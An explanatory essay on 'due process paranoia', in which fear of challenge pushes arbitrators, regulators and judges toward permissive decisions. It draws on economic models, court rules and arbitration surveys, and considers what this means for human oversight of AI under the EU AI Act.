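# How fear of challenge makes overseers deferential, and what this means for AI oversight

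## What is the claim about overseers who fear challenge?

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. Two companies in a dispute choose one or more people to judge it and agree to accept their ruling, called an award. Suppose an arbitrator has already given the defending company two extensions to file its evidence, and it now asks for a third. She thinks the request is unjustified, because the company has had the documents for months and the other side is paying for the delay. But she grants it, because if she refuses and the company loses, its lawyers can tell a court that she never let it present its case, and a court that agrees can annul the award.

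Arbitration lawyers call this "due process paranoia", a phrase from an interviewee in the School of International Arbitration's *2015 International Arbitration Survey*. The broader claim covers any overseer, meaning any person, body or AI system with the power to permit, refuse, correct or stop what another does. People can often challenge an overseer's decision afterwards, through an appeal, a lawsuit, a complaint or public blame. An overseer who expects a challenge may start to avoid the decisions that invite one. If refusals invite challenges, the overseer will refuse too rarely.

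The question matters for AI because much of the regulation relies on someone being able to overrule the system. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system can override its output or stop it. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, this duty applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

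Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. A threat of challenge exists.
2. The overseer perceives the threat, perhaps wrongly.
3. The overseer changes decisions because of it.
4. Oversight gets worse as a result.

Any link can fail while the others hold. The arbitrator may face no real threat, because no court would annul an award over a third extension. She may face a real threat but never think about it. She may worry and refuse anyway, or she may be an easygoing person who would have granted the extension without the threat. The fourth link, which is easy to overlook, fails if the late evidence decides the case and fear pushed her to a better ruling than her own judgement would have produced. Courts review decisions in large part to make decision-makers more careful.

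This also means that evidence for one link does not by itself support the next. Court records can show how often challenges succeed, which helps test the first link and, when compared with what arbitrators believe, the second. The third link is the claim that an arbitrator would have ruled differently if nobody could challenge her ruling. Court records don't show this, and nobody observes it directly.

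A defensive decision is one made to protect the decision-maker, although another would serve the purpose better. Deference is giving way to the party or system under oversight, against one's own best judgement. The arbitrator's extension is both defensive and deferential. An inspector who fails a sound bridge so that nobody can blame her later also makes a defensive decision, but she doesn't defer to anyone.

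### Two kinds of error

The bridge inspector and the arbitrator make opposite mistakes. Wrongful permission is allowing something the overseer should have stopped, such as an extension the company did not need. Wrongful refusal is stopping something she should have allowed, such as an extension for a company whose key witness really was in hospital.

"Weak" oversight here means oversight that wrongly permits too many requests. Oversight can be bad in other ways, since an overseer who refuses everything never wrongly permits anything but is useless. Unless an overseer gets better information, she can usually reduce wrongful permissions only by making more wrongful refusals, and vice versa, so a count of wrongful permissions proves little. Good evidence for the claim would show that overseers with the same kinds of request and the same information permit more once refusals become easier to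 challenge, and that most of the added permissions go to requests that deserved a refusal.

Fear pushes an overseer away from whichever decision is likely to be challenged, so the four links alone don't determine which way she will drift. The strength of that push depends on how likely and how bad she thinks each outcome would be. The dangerous decision is approval for the inspector but seems to be refusal for the arbitrator, because of how the law lets people challenge an award.

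### How a losing party attacks an award

The losing party can ask a court in the country where the arbitration had its legal seat to annul the award (known as "setting aside"). Or it can refuse to pay and oppose enforcement when the winner goes to court. The winner usually has to do this in the loser's home country, because the assets are there.

The New York Convention of 1958, a treaty that 172 states have joined, governs the enforcement of arbitration awards abroad. The International Council for Commercial Arbitration, or ICCA (2024), explains in its handbook for judges that a court applying the treaty may not reopen the merits, even if the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong. The court can refuse enforcement on only seven grounds, which courts are supposed to read narrowly. The losing party must prove five of them. The court can raise the other two itself: that the law does not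 allow the subject to be arbitrated, or that enforcement would violate public policy.

The arbitrator worries about the second ground on the list, that a party received no proper notice or was "unable to present its case". In the forty-five years that ICCA's yearbook has reported on the treaty, courts refused enforcement on the treaty's grounds in around ten per cent of the reported cases. That figure covers all the grounds, so refusals over a party's chance to present its case must be rarer. The share of all awards that fail is presumably much smaller, since most losing parties pay without being taken to court.

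National law sets the terms for annulment. In England, as Remy Gerbay explained in *Due Process Paranoia* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016), a court can set an award aside for a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice. One such irregularity is a breach of the arbitrator's general duty to act fairly and give each party "a reasonable opportunity" to put its case. But the same section of the statute requires arbitrators to avoid unnecessary delay and expense, so on paper the company that has to wait through a third extension also has grounds for complaint.

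Some lawyers take that complaint seriously. The law firm CMS argues that an arbitrator who runs slow proceedings may have broken the procedure the parties agreed on, which is a ground for annulment in most countries. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Due Process Paranoia* (2025) warns that indulging one side can leave the award open to challenge by the other. It cites a Dutch case in which an appeal court upheld the annulment of an award after the tribunal had admitted new evidence late and given the respondent no chance to answer it. The case shows that a permissive ruling can lead to annulment, but it is weak evidence about the third extension because the fault was still that a party did not get to speak. The treaty's seven grounds do not mention delay, and one of them describes almost exactly the complaint a company will make after an arbitrator refuses it more time.

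Gerbay gives several reasons why arbitrators fear challenge. If a court annuls the award, the parties have to fight the dispute again, which costs more than almost any extension would. A party that resents firm treatment may also challenge the arbitrator for bias, and even a failed challenge causes delay and expense. Court proceedings about awards are often public, so they can damage an arbitrator's reputation and her chances of future appointments.

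These reasons are not equally suspect. An arbitrator moved by the first is protecting the parties, and up to a point she is right to. Gerbay allows for this by defining due process paranoia as having three components: a ruling that is too attentive to procedural rights, a belief that the risk of annulment or non-enforcement makes such caution necessary, and an exaggerated view of that risk. Without the exaggeration, he writes, there would be "only sensible risk-averseness". He therefore proposes giving arbitrators better data on what courts actually do.

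The four-link claim does not depend on overseers exaggerating the risk of a challenge. Suppose the arbitrator knows the exact odds of an annulment and grants the extension because an annulment would hurt her career. Her ruling is still defensive, and better data would not change it, because the delay harms someone else. It matters whether the second link depends on a mistaken or a correct estimate of the risk, because information can correct a mistake, but only a change in the rules or incentives can do much about defensiveness based on a correct estimate.

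### How a patient sues a doctor

Doctors are relevant to this question because they make judgement calls under threat of a lawsuit, though they are not overseers in the usual sense. Their response to that threat is called defensive medicine, which is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to reduce the risk of being sued.

According to *An introduction to medical malpractice in the United States* (2009), an injured patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a professional duty, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that damages resulted. Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues (2023) add in *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* that the patient needs to show only that negligence was more likely than not. Few malpractice disputes reach a verdict, and most end in a settlement, often because a trial would cost more than paying.

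A doctor who settles a claim can end up with a record despite having done nothing wrong. When an insurer pays a patient's written claim on a doctor's behalf, it has to report the payment to a national data bank, whatever the merit of the claim, and hospitals can consult the data bank when the doctor applies for a job. Like the arbitrator who faced the failed bias challenge, the doctor is harmed by being challenged even when the challenger has no case. A low rate of successful challenges therefore does not, on its own, show that the fear is irrational.

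Breach is the hardest of the four elements for a doctor to predict. Courts traditionally compare her with her peers, so following common practice usually protects her. But Attaluri and colleagues recount *Helling v. Carey*, in which a patient lost her sight to glaucoma and sued her ophthalmologist for not testing her. The disease is so rare in people under forty that testing them was not standard practice. The ophthalmologist won at trial and on the first appeal, but Washington State's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that the test was cheap and harmless and he should have used it.

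The American Law Institute, which drafts influential restatements of US law, moved further in that direction in 2024. ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes a revised standard of reasonable care that lets juries override customary practice in some cases, although many courts will still rely heavily on custom for now.

A doctor who hears about *Helling* may well decide always to order one more cheap test. It is hard to tell from outside whether that is defensive medicine or just better medicine. This is the fourth link again, since the court thought patients deserved more testing. Fear of a suit can also produce either of the two errors. A doctor commits something like a wrongful permission by giving an insistent patient a scan she believes is pointless, while a surgeon commits a wrongful refusal by turning away a risky patient whom the operation would have helped.

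### Weak oversight without fear

An overseer can be too permissive for reasons unrelated to challenge, and the result may look the same from outside. The arbitrator might grant the third extension because the company's law firm appoints her regularly and she has come to share its views. This is capture, in which an overseer ends up serving the party she is supposed to oversee. Or she might have forty other open cases and no time to check whether the excuse is true. Or the case might depend on engineering data she doesn't understand, so she can't judge how long the evidence should take to prepare.

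Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A benefits officer who approves whatever the software recommends, because it is usually right, shows automation bias. She shows fear of challenge if she believes a recommendation is wrong but approves it anyway, because she would have to answer for the result if she overruled the software.

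The causes differ partly in what the overseer believes. Someone acting from fear thinks the request or output is wrong but lets it through. Someone with automation bias, or without the time or skill to check, does not know it is wrong. A captured overseer might know, or might have stopped noticing. In principle, a test could also separate the causes by guaranteeing that nobody can attack or blame the overseer for the decision, then checking whether the decision changes. The guarantee should remove the fear, but not the backlog, the habit of trusting the software, or the friendly relations with the law firm.

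In practice, the causes mix. An arbitrator who worries about future appointments may fear a public annulment or want to please the firms that hire arbitrators, and she may not know which. Lack of time makes fear worse, because she can grant an extension in one line but needs an afternoon to write reasons for a refusal that will survive a court challenge.

The different causes of deference need different remedies. Training helps an overseer who lacks skill. She may need a lot of it, because IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that it is not always clear how a model arrives at its result. The AI Act mostly addresses this lack of skill. Article 14 requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. According to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, Article 26(2) makes the organisation using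 the system responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support. An overseer with all of that would know when to press the stop button and have the authority to do so, but Article 14 has no provision on what happens to her if she presses it and turns out to be wrong.

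## Why would fear of challenge make an overseer permissive?

Suppose an official decides whether factories can release wastewater into a river. Some discharges would poison the fish and others would do no harm, and she can't be certain which are which. A factory can appeal if she refuses a permit, but the people downstream will probably never hear about a permit she grants for a harmful discharge.

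### The refusal threshold

A discharge is harmful with probability *p*. Permitting a harmful discharge causes society a loss of *H*. Refusing a harmless one costs *L*, because the factory has to pay for treatment it didn't need. Every refusal, right or wrong, also carries an expected personal loss for the official, *c*, which is the probability of a challenge multiplied by how much it would hurt her.

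If she permits the discharge, the expected cost is *pH*. If she refuses, it is (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*. An official who weighs her own costs on the same scale as everyone else's refuses only when permitting looks worse, so when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*. Rearranged, she refuses only if

*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*H* + *L*)

Now let *H* be 9 and *L* be 1, so that a wrongful permission is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

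| What she expects if she refuses | *c* | She refuses if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No challenge | 0 | 0.10 |
| A 1% risk of a challenge that costs her 20 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| The same challenge, with the risk misjudged as 10% | 2 | 0.30 |

Whether 0.12 is a sensible threshold depends on who would bear the loss of 20. If a successful appeal forces everyone through a second hearing, the 20 is a real loss from refusing, and she is right to count it. If the 20 is damage to her career, the right threshold for the public is still 0.10 and her caution is defensive. That caution changes her decision only when *p* lies between 0.10 and 0.12.

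The third row shows exaggerated fear on either reading. If a discharge has a 20% chance of being harmful, society's average loss is 1.8 from permitting it and 0.8 from refusing it. The frightened official counts the loss from refusing as 2.8 and therefore permits it.

The damage grows faster than the fear. If requests are spread evenly over all values of *p*, the average loss to society is 0.45 per request when the official is fearless. The small career worry adds 0.002 to that and the exaggerated one adds 0.2, so ten times the fear does a hundred times the damage. This is because the extra requests an official permits out of slight fear are close calls, where permitting is almost as good as refusing, while greater fear also leads the official to permit requests where refusing is clearly better.

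The model also shows why this kind of leniency is hard to spot. With the same even spread, about four in five of the discharges that she permits only because of the exaggerated fear are harmless. Given the odds she faced, she should still have refused them, because the harmful one in five does so much damage. Someone who later checked her record and saw mostly clean water could easily conclude that she had been right to be lenient.

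### Giving small risks too much weight

Metsch and Gerbay (2020), in *Prospect Theory and due process paranoia*, use prospect theory, a behavioural model of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, to explain arbitrators' fear of challenge. One of the theory's central ideas is the "possibility effect", which means that people give unlikely events more weight in their decisions than the probabilities justify. It is one reason people buy lottery tickets. Metsch and Gerbay conclude that the effect probably leads arbitrators to overweight the risk that a court will annul their award or refuse to enforce it, and so to make worse decisions when a party complains about procedure. An overseer might also take a 1% risk for a 10% risk for a different reason, which is that nobody has told her the real figure.

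An arbitrator could overweight a risk without misjudging it, by knowing that it is 1% and still acting as if it were 4%. With the numbers above, that would make *c* 0.8 and move her threshold to 0.18. The better data that Gerbay proposed would help someone who believed the risk was 10%, but might do little for someone who already knows the figure and can't stop thinking about the one award in a hundred.

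This argument comes from a general theory of choice, though, and doesn't establish how arbitrators in particular weigh risks. An arbitrator who has sat for twenty years without an annulment might just as easily forget the risk exists. The possibility effect also can't explain why arbitrators fear being challenged over refusals in particular. An arbitrator who overweights every small risk should also overweight the risk that the other side will challenge the award because she was too indulgent.

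### Clients who complain only when refused

The threshold model assumes that refusals, unlike permissions, attract challenges. This might be true partly because of who knows about mistakes and who has an interest in reporting them.

Letting people challenge decisions can reveal mistakes. Shavell (2010) explains that disappointed litigants can be expected to have information about possible legal errors, and that a right of appeal lets society use it. But a litigant who won by mistake may have similar information and has no reason to share it.

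Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, based a model of officials on this silence. In the river version, half of the factories that apply for a permit deserve one. The official collects evidence, which points the right way with probability *q*. The factory knows whether it deserves the permit but wants it regardless. The official's superior learns the truth only if he pays for an investigation, so he decides in advance how often to investigate complaints and how often to spot-check permits that nobody complained about. If he finds a mistake, he corrects it and penalises the official.

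Complaining takes a little effort and investigations always find the truth, so a factory complains only if the official has wrongly refused it, not if she has wrongly favoured it.

Suppose the official's evidence is right 80% of the time, and today it points to a refusal. If she refuses, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong, in which case the factory complains, the superior investigates and she is penalized. If she grants the permit, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but she is caught only if the superior happens to check. Prendergast's example uses a simple cost function in which each additional check costs more than the last. Under that function, a superior who cared only about finding mistakes would investigate every complaint, because every complaint is genuine, and one permit in five, because that is how many would be mistaken if officials were honest. The official therefore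 gives in, because her risk of a penalty is 16% (80% of 20%) if she grants the permit and 20% if she honestly refuses.

In general, she will refuse honestly only if

(1 − *q*) × (share of complaints investigated) ≤ *q* × (share of permits checked)

With that cost function, a superior who monitors in the way just described satisfies the condition only if the official's evidence is perfect.

Prendergast assumes that factories never make frivolous complaints, yet the official in the model still gives in. Factories create the pressure to permit just by complaining when a mistake hurts them and staying silent when one helps them.

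The superior can fix the official's incentives, but only by monitoring in ways that look foolish. He has to ignore some complaints he knows are valid, so that she fears complaints less, and check more permits than he otherwise would, so that she fears spot checks more. For the official who is right 80% of the time, the best compromise is to investigate about 95% of complaints and check about 24% of permits, which makes her risk of a penalty 19% whether she grants or refuses the permit. The distortion is larger for officials with worse evidence. In Prendergast's example, if the official is right only 53% of the time, the superior has to leave about 30% of valid complaints uninvestigated. If she is right less often than that, he does better not to try to motivate her at all.

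He can also make her wait longer before deciding. The extra time makes her more certain, and a more certain official has less to fear from a complaint.

Because the superior overlooks some wrongful refusals and searches for wrongful permissions, applicants get the permit less often than they would under ordinary monitoring. A factory owner would see a slow agency that dismisses complaints, and he would be unlikely to guess that it behaves this way to stop its officials from giving him whatever he asks for. A strict agency may employ officials who badly want to be lenient, so we can't infer from the strictness of its final decisions which way fear pushes the people who make them.

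Arrests by Los Angeles police fell after their department began to investigate complaints more seriously, which Prendergast takes as a sign that the incentive matters in practice. He also acknowledges that his model allows only one party to complain, while in many settings someone on the other side would notice a mistake and object. For example, a crime victim can protest when the police let a suspect go. The model fits best when the people harmed by a wrongful permission don't know about it or are too scattered to act, like the people downstream.

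The silence of those harmed by permissiveness doesn't explain arbitration well. A company that has to wait through its opponent's third extension takes part in the proceedings, has lawyers and knows exactly what the delay costs. If arbitrators still fear a challenge from one side more than from the other, the cause must be something other than silence.

### Regulators who avoid criticism

An overseer may also fear criticism that carries no formal penalty. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) develops a theory of public officials who want to do a good job but also to look competent. The working-paper version (Leaver, 2007) quotes a British health service manager who had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

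Her model has a regulator, a company and an audience. The company's costs are either low or high, and only the company knows which. A tough decision, such as forcing prices down, is right if costs are low, and a generous one is right if costs are high. The regulator gets a clue about the costs, which is more reliable if she is able. She knows whether she is able, and the audience, her peers and possible future employers, tries to work it out.

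The company likes generous treatment at least as much as tough treatment. So it announces that it will "squawk" by exposing the regulator's mistakes if she is tough, and say nothing if she is generous.

Suppose able regulators are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that both types are equally common and follow their clues. The audience puts the chance that a regulator is able at 60% after a tough decision that turns out to be right, and at 20% after one that turns out to be wrong. It learns nothing from a generous decision, so the chance stays at 50%. An able regulator who makes a tough decision can therefore expect 56% on average, which is better than the 50% she would get by being generous. A less able one can expect only 44%, so being generous protects her reputation. If she cares about her reputation enough, she will sometimes be generous even when her clue points to toughness.

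A less able regulator can't be generous every time. If less able regulators were never tough, the audience would treat any tough decision as proof of ability, and a less able regulator would gain by making one. In equilibrium, they are sometimes tough and sometimes generous, but they still make too many generous decisions. The bias grows as they care more about their reputation relative to doing the job well.

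In Leaver's model, a regulator's wish to look good distorts her decisions only when one kind of mistake is more visible than the other. If the company exposed mistaken generosity and kept quiet about mistaken toughness, the bias would reverse and she would be too tough. If the audience learned the truth about every decision, or about none, there would be no bias.

Leaver tested the theory on US state public utility commissions, which control what private electricity companies can charge. A commission resets prices through a formal rate review. When a company's costs rise, it can ask for a review. When its costs fall, it keeps the savings unless the commission starts a review to lower prices. Starting a review is the tough decision, and it is visible because the proceedings reveal the company's cost data, whereas outsiders have little to judge if the commission does nothing.

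She couldn't directly measure how much commissioners feared criticism, so she used the length of their terms as a proxy. A commissioner with a short term will soon need another job, so she should care more about her reputation. The squawk theory therefore predicts that longer terms lead to more reviews, especially when costs are falling. The theory of capture predicts the opposite, because a long term gives companies and commissioners time to build the trust that corrupt deals depend on.

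The data covered 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of the states changed their commissioners' terms in that period, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The share of their companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%. Reviews became rarer everywhere, but in states that kept long terms the share fell only from 57% to 25%. The difference between the two declines is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of 15, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Leaver also lined up eleven states by the year they shortened terms, going back to 1976, and found that the share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points when the terms were shortened.

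States that shorten terms may differ in other ways, so Leaver's regressions controlled for features of the companies, commissions and states, and for whether a company had faced a review the year before. Some versions also removed all permanent differences between companies and used past values of the variables to guard against reverse causation. Longer terms didn't reduce reviews in any version. She estimated that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The rise was 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most.

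The yearbooks she relied on didn't consistently record who had asked for each review, so companies seeking higher prices might have produced the pattern. She checked this with household bills. If companies had requested the additional reviews, longer terms should have been associated with higher prices, but each additional year of term was associated with a price about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver puts the saving at around $20 per household per year. That looks too high, because it assumes that a household used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 10,000, which would be closer to the American average at the time, the saving is about $7.

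This is better evidence against capture than for fear. Nobody recorded any squawks, and longer terms also produce more experienced commissioners, who may simply be better at running reviews. Leaver has a good reply to the point about experience, which is that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened terms, when commissioners had lost no experience but had to think about their next job sooner. Still, she acknowledges that the cleanest test would follow individual commissioners as their terms ran out, and she left that to future research. The data also can't rule out that some commissioners were corruptible and that companies found criticism cheaper than bribes.

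### One-sided appeals

In Leaver's model, the company chooses which mistakes to expose, but sometimes the law determines which mistakes can be exposed. In the United States, a convicted defendant can appeal, but the Constitution's ban on trying someone twice for the same offence stops prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* (Stith, 1990) examined how this asymmetry affects judges and the law.

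Suppose a judge must decide mid-trial whether a confession was voluntary, and the verdict depends on it. If she admits the confession and the jury convicts, the defence can ask a higher court to reverse her, but nobody can if she excludes it and the jury acquits. According to *The Justice System in Jeopardy* (Steinglass, 1998), Stith concludes that trial judges will favour defendants except where the law is highly uncertain. One reason is that deciding close questions for the defence leaves fewer issues to appeal, which reduces the work of an overloaded court system. That motive is more respectable than fear of embarrassment, but it also leads the judge to favour the defence.

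Stith adds that the asymmetry shifts the law. Defence lawyers rarely appeal over a confession that was plainly voluntary, so higher courts see mostly doubtful ones. A court that sees only doubtful confessions may come to regard the more doubtful half as involuntary, and since prosecutors can't appeal acquittals, few cases prompt it to loosen the standard. Over time, a ruling that was once overcautious can become correct. If that happens, comparing judges' fears with the reversal rate will make the fears look more reasonable than they originally were.

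Steinglass mentions that a conscientious judge might instead rule for the prosecution on close questions, because a higher court could then correct her if she was wrong. He thinks this is much less likely, but some overseers may welcome review. The asymmetry in appeals is also narrower than it sounds. *Government Appeals in Criminal Cases* (2008) notes that federal prosecutors have been able to appeal a wide range of rulings since 1971. And even if a judge's rulings favor defendants, verdicts will not necessarily favor them too. Khanna's *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?* (2001) argues that prosecutors who get only one chance at a conviction may spend more on the trial, which could even increase the number of innocent people convicted.

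Some judges avoided challenge without favouring anyone in particular. Prosecutors can appeal certain rulings made before a trial begins but lose that right once the court has sworn in a jury. *The Government Appeal Process* (2018) recounts that, for a time, some judges who feared reversal waited until the jury had been chosen before they ruled. This is only an anecdote about an unspecified number of judges, but it illustrates the third link of the claim, because the judges changed what they did based on who could appeal and when.

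A judge who fears reversal may still favour one side when both have equal rights of appeal. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models a trial judge who has no favourite side and agrees completely with the higher court about the law. Either litigant can appeal if he loses, and the more effort he puts into the appeal, the more likely he is to find a mistake that will convince the higher court. A litigant with more resources can mount a stronger appeal, so a judge who dislikes reversal enough will lean towards him. The gap in resources can be large. In US federal civil cases filed in 2016, the plaintiff had no lawyer in about a quarter of cases, and the defendant had none in about 3%.

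In arbitration, both companies usually have lawyers and either can attack the award. Based on these models, an imbalance could still arise if one company is more willing to litigate, or if the law takes a complaint about being cut short more seriously than one about delay, as the New York Convention seems to.

### Which way fear pushes

The threshold model can accommodate challenges from both sides. If permitting a request also has an expected personal cost to the official, *d*, she refuses when

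*p* > (*L* + *c* − *d*) / (*H* + *L*)

Only the difference between *c* and *d* matters. An official who faces angry lawyers whatever she decides may be miserable, but if both sides can hurt her equally, her threshold returns to 0.10. High anxiety among overseers is therefore poor evidence that they are lenient. This resembles Leaver's result that full publicity removes the bias.

If only permissions attract challenges, the same fear makes the official strict. With *c* at zero and *d* at 0.2, she refuses whenever *p* is above 0.08. With *d* at 2, she refuses everything, including a discharge that she knows to be harmless, because refusing costs 1 and permitting costs 2. The bridge inspector who fails a sound bridge is in this position. (A cost that fell only on harmful permissions would be less crude, because it would rise with *p*.)

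The same ruling can be both permissive and strict. A judge who excludes a confession is strict with the prosecution and lenient with the defendant. It is therefore safer to predict that a frightened overseer will lean towards whoever can do her more harm. She becomes permissive if that is the party asking for permission, and strict if it is someone who would suffer from the permission or blame her for it afterwards.

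Fear of challenge should make overseers most permissive in close cases and when they doubt their own judgement, since overseers with such doubts have the most to lose if someone checks their work. Evidence would count against this prediction if it showed that overseers became no more lenient when their refusals became easier to challenge, or that those who could be blamed only for what they permitted were also lenient.

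## What do users and arbitrators say about timid tribunals?

Most arbitrations are private, so outsiders can't count how often a tribunal (the arbitrator or panel deciding a case) gives in to a request it should have refused. The best-known evidence comes from surveys of people who work in arbitration. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London ran four of these surveys between 2015 and 2025, sponsored by the law firm White & Case.

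### How the phrase began

For the 2015 survey, the School of International Arbitration at Queen Mary collected 763 questionnaires and then interviewed 105 people, including arbitrators, academics, in-house lawyers and outside counsel. One question asked what single improvement they would make to international arbitration. Respondents repeatedly brought up the fear of challenge, which one interviewee called "due process paranoia", and it came up in nearly all the interviews.

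Many interviewees described tribunals that repeatedly extended deadlines, admitted new evidence late in the case or tolerated other disruptive behaviour by counsel. The interviewees attributed this to fear of a challenge, but a lawyer who watches a tribunal grant a fourth extension can only guess why.

The arbitrators interviewed called the phenomenon "both problematic and commonplace", and many said the concern had influenced their own decisions.

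Interviewees generally sympathised with tribunals' caution, though they often blamed it for part of arbitration's cost and slowness. They disagreed about whether it could be fixed. Some thought it was inherent in a system that the parties create by agreement and largely control. Others thought successful challenges were too rare to justify so much caution, a claim that can be checked against court records.

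The questionnaire also asked for arbitration's three worst features. Cost came first with 68%, and "lack of effective sanctions during the arbitral process" came second with 46%. Some interviewees said that most arbitration rules already give arbitrators the power to be firm, but that arbitrators don't use it. If that is right, giving a frightened tribunal more powers may achieve little.

Most respondents also did not want to give losing parties another way to attack an award, and 77% opposed any appeal on the merits in commercial arbitration. Companies' own lawyers were less content with the current system, and their third most common complaint was the lack of such an appeal.

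### The objection that there is nothing to fear

Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2018 International Arbitration Survey* drew on 922 questionnaires and 142 interviews. When the researchers asked what change would make arbitration more efficient, the most prominent theme was how arbitrators conduct proceedings. Many users wanted arbitrators to be bolder and, if necessary, to impose financial penalties for delaying tactics. A number of respondents cited due process paranoia as a probable reason arbitrators weren't already doing so, and the researchers listed it among the main obstacles to efficiency.

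This time, however, several counsel and arbitrators vigorously disputed the explanation, calling it misleading because arbitrators should be confident that the courts at the seat will support them. Some added that parties choose "arbitration-friendly" seats partly because judges there readily let arbitrators run the proceedings.

This argument shows at most that arbitrators have no good reason to be afraid. They may still be afraid, just as many people fear flying even though they know it is safe. The objection applies to the first of the four links, that a threat exists, but not to the second. It also fits poorly with what arbitrators admitted in 2015. A better version of the objection would be that arbitrators who blame the courts are making excuses for something else, such as not having read the file.

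As a compromise, the researchers suggested that the fear may arise more when an award might need enforcement in a country whose judges are less supportive of arbitration. This is plausible, since an arbitration can be seated in London while the loser's assets are in a country with much less predictable courts. It could be tested by checking whether the same arbitrator, sitting in London, is firmer when the parties' assets are in countries with supportive courts. But the researchers offered the idea only as a possibility and had no such comparison to support it.

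### More complaints about caution

In 2019, Queen Mary University of London and the law firm Pinsent Masons surveyed people involved in construction arbitration. Respondents most often blamed inefficiency on the parties' tactics (53%) and poor case management by arbitrators (51%), according to *New Int'l Arbitration Study Offers Construction Dispute Insight*, by the law firm Troutman. Troutman took this as a sign that due process paranoia was still a prominent concern. The 51% alone doesn't show that, because arbitrators can also manage cases badly through inexperience. But the Canadian Bar Association's *Global survey on international construction arbitration* notes that interviewees brought up the paranoia themselves.

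The same survey gives a reason to doubt that arbitrators give in to protect their future appointments. Pinsent Masons reports that 68% of respondents look for an arbitrator who is willing to make difficult decisions, including on procedure. If they act on that preference, an arbitrator who wants more work should be firm. But they may not always act on it, since a company with a weak case might well prefer someone lenient.

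Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2021 International Arbitration Survey*, based on 1,218 questionnaires and 198 interviews, addressed timid tribunals only indirectly. It asked what would make other arbitration rules, or the institutions that administer cases, more attractive. Respondents could choose up to three answers, and 21% chose rules that gave arbitrators extensive powers to manage cases, including robust sanctions. The same share chose financial penalties for arbitrators who cause delay.

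Several respondents said that arbitrators were still too cautious. One interviewee complained that this "timid" approach gave clients a bad impression of arbitration, and others described tribunals that failed to deal with "guerrilla tactics". The researchers concluded, as some interviewees had in 2015, that the concern was less that arbitrators lacked powers than that they were reluctant to use them. The survey shows that the complaint persisted but gives little evidence of its cause.

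Respondents were also willing to give up some procedure to make their cases cheaper or faster. The most popular choice, at 61%, was to give up unlimited length for written submissions, and 38% would forgo oral hearings on procedural issues. This may only partly reassure an arbitrator who imposes a page limit, because the respondents were answering in general terms. She has to worry about a party that has just lost and whose lawyers are looking for grounds to challenge the award.

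### Frightened or busy?

The largest of the four surveys is Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, with 2,402 questionnaires and 117 interviews. Asked to pick which one of five behaviours most harmed efficiency, 24% of respondents chose counsel's adversarial approach, 23% chose lack of proactive case management by arbitrators, and 22% chose "over-lawyering", such as excessively long submissions. The rest chose delayed or lengthy awards or excessive formality.

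Counsel were more critical of arbitrators than respondents as a whole were, with 28% of counsel choosing arbitrators' lack of proactivity. Arbitrators were most critical of over-lawyering, which 35% chose. In interviews, a number of people from both groups wanted arbitrators to be more "decisive and courageous", particularly about procedure.

A call for courage suggests that arbitrators are afraid of something, but the researchers don't say what. Their chapter on efficiency never mentions due process paranoia. They write instead that "some arbitrators are too busy to be proactive", and interviewees saw excessive caseloads as a primary issue. Some proposed bonuses and penalties to encourage arbitrators to accept fewer appointments. These might help with overwork but would do little to reduce fear of annulment.

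The 2025 survey comes closest to linking timidity with challenges when it discusses early determination, which means dismissing a hopeless claim or defence without a full hearing. Almost half of respondents (49%) chose it as one of the best ways to improve efficiency. But interviewees had significant concerns about due process, and a number of them called on courts not to annul awards solely because a tribunal had dismissed a claim early. They probably saw annulment as a real risk, but their request doesn't show that any tribunal let a hopeless claim proceed out of fear.

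Respondents had five answers to choose from, and fear of challenge wasn't one of them, so the missing phrase isn't evidence that the fear has faded. The four surveys also asked different questions, so their percentages don't form a trend.

### How far to trust the answers

The surveys give no figure for how many arbitrators feel due process paranoia or how many rulings it has changed. It came up in nearly all the 2015 interviews, which shows that people in arbitration talk about it a lot. The 23% from 2025 doesn't measure the paranoia either, because it leaves out everyone who considered passive arbitrators the second-worst problem and includes people who were thinking of arbitrators with too many cases.

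*Need We Be Cruel to Be Kind* (*Journal of International Arbitration*, 2017) calls attempts by parties or counsel to rig the process "fortunately rare". The arbitrators who called the paranoia commonplace may still have been right, because an arbitrator can be too cautious about ordinary requests from honest lawyers.

The respondents weren't a random sample, because anyone with an interest in arbitration could fill in the 2025 questionnaire. Most interviewees had agreed in the questionnaire to be contacted. Lawyers annoyed with slow tribunals may have been especially keen to take part. Over a quarter of respondents had been involved in at most two arbitrations in the previous five years. Those with more than thirty cases in that time mainly blamed counsel.

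The 2025 survey also gives a reason to treat such answers with caution. It asked about people's experience of how often losing parties pay voluntarily, but some interviewees admitted that they had answered from their perceptions. The researchers noted that a single case of non-payment could colour someone's whole assessment. For the same reason, a lawyer who once sat through five extensions might overestimate how often tribunals give in.

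Counsel and arbitrators also have an interest in blaming each other. The same lawyer can ask for a third extension in one case and complain about a tribunal that granted one in another. The two groups overlap, since 14% of the 2025 respondents split their time about equally between arbitrating and representing parties.

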